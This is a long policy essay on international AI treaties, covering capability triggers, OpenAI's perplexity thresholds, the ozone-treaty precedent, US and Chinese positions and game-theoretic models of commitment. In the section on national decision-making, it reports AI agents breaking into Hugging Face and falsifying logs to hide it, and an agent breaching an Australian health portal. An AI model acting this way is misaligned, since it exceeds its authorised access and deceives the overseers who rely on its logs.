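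The drafters could settle this by putting the burden of proof on developers, which Miotti and Wasil favour and which is normal in other high-risk industries. Northland could then no longer keep its run going by casting doubt on a test, because doubt would count against it. But Miotti and Wasil concede that developers can't yet provide the ideal evidence, an explanation of how their systems reach conclusions. If the institutes insisted on it, no model above the threshold would pass, and the conditional treaty would in effect be a halt from the first day. Sceptical governments would presumably see this and be reluctant to sign. If the institutes had to prove danger instead, training would continue through every dispute. Drafters of such a treaty have to choose a rule somewhere between these two, and that choice probably matters more than how they define the trigger.

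Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, proposed in September 2026 to replace the single red line with graded levels of response. To use invented levels, Northland and Southland might agree that when a model can explain published biology to a beginner, its government notifies the other. When it can correct a beginner's laboratory mistakes, the two governments test it together. When it can guide the whole process, training stops. Governments give up less under the first two steps than under an all-or-nothing halt, so they have less reason to dispute them, and they would have worked together on easy cases before a hard one arrived. But they give up as much under the last step as they would have under the single red line, so Northland could comply with the first two for years and then dispute the third.

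A further objection is that a trigger lets companies build models that stop just short of it. The usual reply is to test models during training and set a buffer below the trigger, which works if progress is gradual. At the recent pace, the compute behind the largest training runs grows by about half in three months, so parties that tested that often could choose a buffer to match. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, and a new technique on that scale could carry a model from well below the buffer to well past the trigger between two tests. People who expect such jumps should prefer a low cap, but nobody knows how low it would have to be to leave room for one.

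### OpenAI's thresholds

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a series of triggers instead of a single one. In a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, the company argued for limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, and said these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. At each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before going further. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable.

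The proposal is addressed to AI developers, not to states. It specifies neither a figure for any threshold nor who would enforce one. Earlier in 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In an essay published on 22 November, before the November proposal, Pachocki asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold, Anews reported.

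The most concrete part is the yardstick. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers split a text into N pieces, called tokens, and record the probability p that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity is attractive for a treaty because it can be compared with a fixed threshold, such as 6, whereas two governments can argue for years about whether a model "could guide a novice".

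Perplexity depends on how a developer splits the text into tokens. Suppose two companies have models that predict the same passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −2,600 for both. The first company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and gets a perplexity of exp(2), or about 7.4. The second splits it into 1,500 and gets about 5.7. A duty that begins when perplexity falls below 6 would apply to the second company but not the first. Parties could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They could also keep the test passages secret so that no one trains on them. They would have to agree on both measures in advance.

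Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories will find their scores hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. The failure to capture reasoning improvements is the more serious problem for a treaty. If these techniques make a model more dangerous while its perplexity stays the same, the model can reach the level of danger the treaty is meant to address without crossing the agreed threshold.

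OpenAI also points out that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether its rivals applied similar standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while when it wants to. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a foreign test triggered a halt that the developer opposed. OpenAI would also benefit from standards that slow its competitors too.

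### From Vienna to Montreal

The main precedent for agreeing first and writing the duties later comes from efforts to protect the ozone layer. By the early 1980s many scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it, but governments couldn't agree on controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity that its manufacturers could easily meet.

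In March 1985, states signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which contained no controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. It committed them to do research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", and it set out a procedure for adopting protocols, the later agreements that contain the detailed duties. A resolution from the same conference asked the United Nations Environment Programme to continue the talks on CFCs and to convene a new conference in 1987 if possible.

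Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, before researchers had established the cause, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The parties later tightened these limits into a complete phase-out.

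This is an encouraging story, but the convention may deserve less credit than it usually gets. It did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments adopted the protocol it was supposed to prepare, so its legal duties can hardly have produced that agreement. The parts that mattered were probably more modest: negotiators who already knew each other's positions, a target date, and a forum where they could respond to the news from Antarctica.

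CFCs were also an easier problem than frontier AI. A small number of chemical companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes, so a country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. Nothing would similarly replace a frontier model that a country gave up while its rival kept one. On the other hand, AI chips come from even fewer companies than CFCs did. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which helped bring nearly every state in, and an AI agreement could restrict chip exports in the same way.

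The timing is harder to copy. The protocol came thirty months after the convention, and the freeze took effect in July 1989, more than four years after the convention. At the current rate of growth, the compute used in the largest training runs would increase about fiftyfold in thirty months and roughly nine-hundredfold in the time from the convention to the freeze.

### Frameworks for AI

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among those that signed when it opened for signature that September, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and it had not done so a year after opening.

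The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and would do little about frontier models. Article 3 does not require a party to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research and development on unreleased systems, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Northland's training run in 2030 would probably fall outside the treaty for that last reason alone. Under Article 16, each party is to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it makes that judgement for itself. The parties may also discuss supplements to the convention, so they could in principle add a protocol on frontier AI, but they have no list of protocols to work through and no deadline for finishing one.

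*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024), by researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes that states quickly adopt a convention together with specific protocols on the most urgent issues. The convention would set out shared aims, such as spreading the benefits of AI, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions about humanity's future. One protocol would cover global public safety and security. Risk above an "unacceptable" level would trigger a duty on developers to stop until adequate safety and control measures existed.

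The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas also favour a framework convention. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, they argue that separate treaties on separate AI problems would fragment the law, and that a framework can make some duties precise and leave others vague, depending on what governments will accept and how much researchers know. They recognise that a framework could end up too broad to matter. To prevent this, they propose listing the future protocols at the start, with a timetable for each, and setting up the institution and the verification methods in the convention itself.

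The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a looser arrangement. On 23 November 2026, he closed a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling on states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica (2026). He asked states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026; The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

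Despite its name, this would not be a framework convention. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold states to his deadline.

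The call has more support among other governments. Gill said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of the AI industry had signed a separate appeal from Paris. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. This would give countries without frontier companies some influence, because frontier companies want customers in those countries.

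Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and the summit's co-host, made a similar suggestion. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a frontier model in an emergency, she said yes, and that the switch should be a condition of buying the service. It would work like a conditional duty, except that Barbados would decide when the emergency had begun. A small state could get this by contract without waiting for a treaty. But the switch would protect Barbados only from models it buys, not from an attack by a model running somewhere else.

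### Intelsat

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, published in 2025 by the research nonprofit Forethought, considers how several countries might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It suggests as a model Intelsat, the business that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Earlier writers usually looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Like AGI, satellites had commercial and strategic value, and the United States was well ahead in developing them.

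Intelsat's founders postponed the hardest question, how much power the United States would keep. They signed interim agreements under which the US representative, the company Comsat, started with about 61% of the investment and the votes. The agreements required a committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969. The permanent agreements, which entered into force in 1973, limited each member to 40% of the votes on the governing board.

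Intelsat is one of the better examples of a leading state that promised to renegotiate and later gave up some control. The United States had a reason to share control, because a global network needs stations and customers in other countries. A country that leads in AI might need its partners much less, although it would still want their chips, money and markets. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An Intelsat for AI could similarly bring together the United States and its allies without changing the race with China.

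### Frameworks that stay empty

States have often joined a framework agreement and then refused the detailed duties that followed. The United States ratified the UN's climate convention in 1992. In 1997 the parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries. The United States, then the world's largest emitter, signed the protocol but never ratified it, and remained a party to the convention. A state that joins a framework normally has no duty to accept its protocols. Northland could therefore join a convention on AI in 2027 and decline every protocol that would slow its companies down.

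Supporters reply that a framework requires little of states and may prove useful. If a serious accident changes governments' minds, they will already have a forum, a scientific panel and some draft texts, as they did when the ozone hole was discovered over Antarctica. Supporters add that for many states the alternative is no treaty at all, rather than a strong one. This is convincing as long as the framework doesn't replace something better. A government under pressure to act might relieve that pressure by pointing to its membership and its attendance at annual meetings.

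Deadlines help only if states lose something by missing them. The interim Intelsat agreements stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, so delay extended terms that suited the United States. The permanent agreements took effect about three years after the target date of January 1970. An AI framework could instead make delay unattractive by setting a strict default. Suppose the parties agree in 2027 that a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on training compute will take effect in 2029 unless they have adopted a protocol on testing by then. Northland, which wants to train larger models, would then have a reason to finish the protocol on time.

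A government that accepted this default would be taking on a binding limit with a two-year delay, and would judge it much as it would any other limit. The sceptical minister would want to know how likely the talks were to fail. If she put the chance at 5%, she might sign, and Southland would then have a reason to let the talks fail.

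## The case for keeping decisions national

A government can also refuse to make any such promises. It may still limit training, test models or warn its neighbours, but it decides each time whether to do so. The United States and China both hold versions of this position, for different reasons.

The best argument for keeping decisions national is that nobody can foresee what a treaty on AI will need to cover. In 2024, Karnofsky's main example of a trigger was a model that helps someone build a weapon. In July 2026, a different danger caused alarm. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Less than three months later, six American companies promised at the White House to ensure their models do not hack into systems in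 unintended ways. A treaty written in 2024 around weapons advice would not have covered this danger, and its parties would probably still be negotiating an amendment to add it.

Even the terminology for AI is unsettled. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A president can change a definition by signing an order, but changing one in a treaty would require the agreement of other governments, many of which would also have to ratify the change.

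Separate national rules also let countries learn from each other's mistakes. If one country demands two weeks of testing and another six months, outsiders can compare the results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed in November that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Even Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that national action was "indispensable" and favoured cooperation "without imposing a single model". However, countries cannot learn from a mistake that nobody survives, so this argument does not answer Scher and colleagues, who fear such a mistake.

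A rival may also cheat. If Northland halts and Southland secretly trains on, Northland is worse off than it would have been without a treaty, because it gave up its lead trusting Southland to halt too. Many in Washington think something like this has happened before. The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity talks, both of which led to agreements that Washington came to believe disadvantaged American companies. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. It did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. Since distillation costs a fraction of the original training, a company could use it to close much of the gap without exceeding a compute cap.

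Limits on AI development also harm people, though nobody can identify them. If stronger models would lead to treatments that prevent 100,000 deaths a year, to use an invented figure, a ten-year halt would result in a million more deaths. Scher and colleagues' exemption for medical technology would prevent some of these deaths, but supporters of a halt still have to accept that the true number may be large.

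The last argument concerns voters, since the Northlanders who elected a new government before 2030 may have wanted something quite different from what the previous government signed in 2027, perhaps even stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and wrote that "it can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. If a majority of Congress agreed with her and the president signed the law, the United States could do this without China's agreement.

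### The American position

The Trump administration objects to foreign control more than to caution. Trump has rejected both "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported. In September, when he and President Xi agreed to set up an alert system for AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He sounded a little softer at the Asia-Pacific summit in November, where he called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements" and said "we have to watch it". These statements don't commit him to a particular rule, at home or abroad.

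Bessent, his Treasury Secretary, gave a fuller account on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the new dialogue with Beijing to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two governments to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide". The remarks that The Straits Times reported contain no limit on what either country may build, and the only cooperation he described was the alert channel and the exchange of testing practices.

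In May, Bessent told CNBC that he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would settle on its own best practices and values and "then roll those out to the world".

So the administration wants to write international rules and remain free to change them, rather than reject such rules altogether. People in other countries could object that they would then live under rules made by a government they did not elect, which is similar to Trump's objection to globalist regulation.

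### The Chinese position

China's government also makes the sovereignty argument, but it wants states to discuss common rules at the United Nations. Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution for AI, and says all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use the technology. It opposes exclusive groups and trade barriers that hold other countries back, and proposes no limit on how capable models may become.

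A UN-centred approach does little to limit Beijing's freedom of action, because the General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations and China has a veto in the Security Council. The approach also appeals to developing countries, many of which worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about frontier models.

China has been willing to sign broad declarations that set no limits on anyone's models. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, it signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, it was among 58 countries that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI in a text that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

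China's domestic plans suggest that it does not intend to slow down on AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. But the target is for use, and China could pursue it with models no stronger than today's. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races", including in manufacturing and robotics, while Americans concentrate on artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a cap on the largest training runs would disrupt China's plans less than America's.

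Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department under President Biden, doubts that China is indifferent to frontier AI. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories openly complain about their shortage of computing power, and concludes that China is behind because it lacks the means. He thinks Chinese negotiators would use their position to demand concessions.

When the American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls on chips, four people who attended told the newspaper. Jake Sullivan, speaking from the American side, described the same attitude when he said that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap. Their suspicion is not unreasonable.

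Whether limits would preserve an American lead depends on what they apply to. A low cap on new training runs would mainly hold back the companies that can afford the largest ones, currently American companies. A freeze on the number of chips in each country would instead lock in the American advantage. Scher and colleagues' draft caps training but lets everyone keep their existing models and chips, so American companies would keep their stronger models throughout the halt. A Chinese negotiator could welcome the cap and still have good reason to contest that clause.

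Keeping decisions national also has a disadvantage for China. The United States sets its own export controls and can tighten them at any time. It currently allows some sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors, but without a binding agreement China has no legal promise from the United States that those sales will continue.

### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September agreement to keep talking and set up an alert channel may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reported. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Presumably neither would want to freeze the race, because the United States would give up its lead and China would give up its chance to catch up. McGuire still thinks dialogue could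 help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the realistic goal is for countries to discuss how each sees the dangers of AI and what each can do within its own system to reduce them. Each government would still make its own decisions.

McGuire knows the subject well, but judgements about what is politically possible have quickly become outdated. In May another analyst, Aalok Mehta, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI. Four months later the American president agreed to a formal dialogue. A dialogue is much less than a binding limit, and this one followed a summer of incidents that frightened both governments, so how much more they can agree to may depend on what further incidents occur.

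### Mottley's off-switch

Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, also argues from sovereignty but reaches a very different conclusion from Trump's. Her country buys frontier AI and has little influence over how it is built, so she wants at least the power to switch it off. She also argued at the Bridgetown summit that only governments willing to regulate and legislate can rein in the concentration of power, according to dpa-AFX. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reported that she called for countries to develop AI locally to safeguard their sovereignty.

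To build such a switch, Barbados could, for example, require the company by contract to cut off service when the government asks, or order telecom operators to block the connection. Either would be easy to do, but the loss of service could be hard to bear. If hospitals and banks had come to depend on the model, Barbados would need a way to run them without it, or no prime minister would dare to use the switch. Neither method would stop a model whose weights someone had already copied onto a local computer.

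Governments also need people who can tell when an emergency has begun. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Gill, citing the World Bank's latest World Development Report, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A country without such a team may get little use from the right to switch a model off.

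Bargaining power is another problem. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company that disliked the condition could refuse to sell there. The company could hardly do so if the whole Caribbean, or the European Union, insisted on the same condition. But each of those states would have to promise the others not to accept a better deal without it. A small state may therefore need a binding agreement with other buyers to keep its decisions national.

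### What this position accepts

Governments that reject binding duties have accepted voluntary ones. The best-known American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

All of the accord's duties fall on the companies. Each is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these clauses at length, and none requires a company to stop training or to tell the government what an auditor found.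 Business Standard pointed out that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, though Trump called it "morally binding". American law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive their customers, so one that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might get into trouble, but that would be true without the accord. The text leaves open that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as finished.

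The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, covers more issues and more countries. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it first, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta stayed out, and the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting. Macron promoted the appeal in Bridgetown two weeks later, by which time more leaders had signed.

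In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), evaluators are to pay special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control, and the signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. The signatories will also strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether to create an international mechanism for this.

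Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders.

Like the accord, the Call is a declaration without legal force. The French announcement contained no timetable and no sanctions, Libnanews reported, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call had no means of enforcement. The promise on liability could eventually provide one. If the signatories passed laws letting victims sue a developer, a company that ignored a known danger could lose a great deal of money in a national court, even though no one could sue it for breaking the Call.

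### Which arguments count against which duties

The argument from lost benefits counts only against limits on development. If stronger models would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, delaying their release by two weeks for testing would lead to about 4,000 deaths, compared with a million from the ten-year halt. That is still a serious loss, but a test that caught one serious danger could easily prevent more deaths than the delay caused. A duty to warn another country about an escaped agent would not delay any treatments.

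Cheating also matters most for limits, because a state that secretly breaks a compute cap gains on the state that keeps it. If Southland hides an incident it promised to report, Northland is as uninformed as it would have been without the promise. The main danger is that Northland had come to rely on Southland and stopped watching for itself. Tests fall in between, because a state that honestly shares its methods and results may teach a rival something useful and get nothing back. China's fear that an agreement would lock in an American lead applies to some limits on development, but hardly to warnings.

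AI changes quickly, which is a problem for any duty that depends on a number or a named technique, including most compute caps and many tests. A promise to tell another government when an AI system escapes into its networks would have needed little rewriting since 2024, although officials would still have to agree on how serious an incident must be. National and regional laws go out of date too, including the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A technical body could update the rules, but this would strengthen the objection about voters because the body's members would be unelected.

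Of the four objections, only this one applies to every binding duty, even the mildest. It would also apply to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and China have both joined. Democracies regularly bind their successors by treaty, usually after a vote in parliament, and most treaties let a later government leave. The objection is much stronger against a promise to obey rules that an international council will write in 2030 than against a fixed duty that legislators can read before they vote.

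The case for keeping decisions national is weakest where the harm falls on people abroad. VOA reported that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. Australians have no vote in the United States, which regulates OpenAI. A duty to warn them would take very little power away from American voters, who could still decide how American companies train their models.

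## Whether a promise survives once states know who is ahead

In 2027, two hypothetical states, Northland and Southland, don't know which of them will lead in 2030, so each has a reason to want a mutual halt. By 2030 they know that Northland is six months ahead, and Northland may gain more by racing than by keeping its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: both sides would benefit from an agreement, but one will later do better by breaking it and can't convincingly promise not to. If Southland sees this coming in 2027, it may refuse to sign, or sign and prepare to race anyway.

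The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a party can gain by limiting its own freedom. A company can borrow more easily, for example, if banks can sue it. No court can hold a powerful state to its promises in the same way. Schelling argued that many agreements hold without a court because each side will want the other's trust again. He suggested dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that cheating on any one step isn't worth losing the rest. This suits trade, where there is usually another shipment, but a race to superintelligence might have a final step, after which the winner no longer needs anyone's trust.

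### A worked example

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a state, that losing costs it 8, and that an agreement not to race gives each state 2. (All the numbers are invented.) A state with a probability *p* of winning can expect racing to be worth

10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 8.

At even odds, racing is worth 1 to each state and the agreement is worth 2, so both sign. By 2030, Northland is certain to win if it races. Leaving the agreement would now give it 10 instead of 2, so it leaves. If Northland had already had an 80% chance of winning in 2027, racing would have been worth 6.4 and it would not have signed.

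A government signs only if it puts its chance of winning below 56%. If both governments put their own chances at 60%, neither signs, even though at least one of them must be overestimating.

Now suppose that racing also carries a 10% chance of a disaster, such as an AI system escaping human control, in which each state loses 100 whoever wins. The agreement prevents this disaster. The risk lowers the expected value of racing by 10 for each state.

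| Northland's chance of winning | Value of racing without the shared danger | Value of racing with the shared danger | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −9 | 2 |
| 80% | 6.4 | −3.6 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Both states now sign whatever their odds of winning, and even a state certain to win stays in the agreement. This would still hold if the chance of disaster were a little lower, as long as it stayed above 8%. At 8%, the expected loss from disaster equals what a certain winner gains by leaving.

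Whether Northland stays depends on what its own government believes the chance to be. If its ministers put it at 3%, Northland will leave, even if Southland's ministers put it at 15% and are right. Most of the AI researchers in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, and none of them was deciding for a government.

The example simplifies by treating each state as a single decision-maker, giving both the same payoffs, and letting a state leave without penalty. It also assumes that the agreement removes the danger. If Southland is secretly training anyway, Northland faces the disaster whether or not it stays, so it might as well try to win.

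The assumption most likely to fail is that the danger is the same whoever builds the system. Northland's ministers might believe that a race between two states is very dangerous but that their own country, with a six-month lead, could proceed carefully alone. If they put the risk of proceeding alone at 3%, leaving the agreement is worth 7 and they leave. For the promise to hold, the leading state must therefore fear its own next model as well as the race.

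Even so, the agreement in this example depends mostly on states believing that they share a danger. Without that belief, a state that is certain to win will stay only if the agreement is worth more to it than victory or if leaving carries a heavy penalty.

### A long future helps and hinders

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation between states into two stages. First they bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then they have to keep it, although each could gain in the short run by cheating. For the second stage, he assumes that once either state catches the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

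Suppose a state gets *z* a year while both sides comply, *a* a year while it cheats unnoticed, and loses *c* a year once cooperation has ended. The other side needs Δ years to notice and respond, and the state discounts future gains at a rate *r*. In Fearon's model it will keep the agreement if

*r* × Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

If *z* is 0.5, *a* is 3 and *c* is 1 (also invented values), the right side is 0.47. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year would comply even if the other side needed four and a half years to notice cheating. A government that discounts it by 50%, perhaps because it faces an election, would comply only if the other side could notice within about eleven months.

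This is the usual argument that a long shared future makes promises easier to keep. It fails when one state gets far enough ahead. Fearon assumes that the end of cooperation hurts both sides, but the state that is ahead may welcome it. If Northland would get 0.5 a year or more after a collapse, at least as much as it gets by complying, then *c* is −0.5 or lower. The right side of the formula is then zero or below, and no inspection is fast enough to keep Northland in the agreement.

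Fearon's main finding is that a long future also makes agreements harder to reach. States will have to live with the terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for good ones. In one of his examples, one of two deals is worth 20% more to a state than the other, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest case, they take a year on average to agree. At a discount rate of 5%, his formula gives two years, which is a long time in frontier AI.

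Fearon is less sure of this result when states can compromise between their demands, and they could set a compute cap or a chip quota at almost any level. But his model also suggests that states will agree sooner on terms that expire sooner, which counts in favour of the fixed period that Finke recommends.

When governments doubt that they could enforce any deal, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring possible, to sign vague commitments for other political purposes, or not to bargain at all. This fairly describes most AI diplomacy up to 2026. Fearon also warns that studies of past negotiations may miss the cases where fear of cheating mattered most, because governments seldom negotiate seriously over deals they expect the other side to break. Such studies often find that this fear mattered little, as Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found for the 1978 economic summit in Bonn.

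Bargaining could also make an agreement possible when Northland has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is worth 6.4 to Northland and −4.4 to Southland, so both would prefer an unequal agreement that gave Northland 7 and Southland −3. Northland might keep more chips, for instance, or Southland might pay it. Fearon shows that between equally powerful states, unequal agreements are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. The temptation is weaker if that state would lose a lot without an agreement, as Southland would here, but Southland would still be giving up its chance to catch up.

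Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner considered a different remedy in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two governments make a trade agreement without knowing how much pressure they will later face from their own industries. An escape clause lets either government temporarily suspend its duties if it accepts a penalty that both agreed on beforehand. If the penalty is too light, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement is worth little, but if it is too heavy, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement. With the right penalty, the agreement lasts longer, and states reach it more easily because they don't fear getting stuck with bad terms.

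This works less well for limits on training. A government that raises steel tariffs for two years can lower them again, and most of the trade will return. If Northland suspended the halt for six months, it would come back with a finished model. An escape clause fits better with duties like announcing training runs or sharing test results, where a lapse does less lasting damage. (Leaving a treaty for good is a separate matter, and depends on its withdrawal clause.)

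### Do treaties change what states do?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) used methods from medical research to study this question in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine statistically and covered 53 treaties.

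Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties were associated with harm. For example, studies found that child labour was higher after states joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

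Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature that seemed to help. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is a problem for the many AI proposals that rely on audits and disclosure, although no one can punish a breach without detecting it. The study doesn't show how severe a penalty has to be, because its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted public "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties.

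Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. One likely reason is that a trading partner can retaliate quickly, by itself, and against only the offender. An AI agreement could copy some of this by making chip supply depend on compliance.

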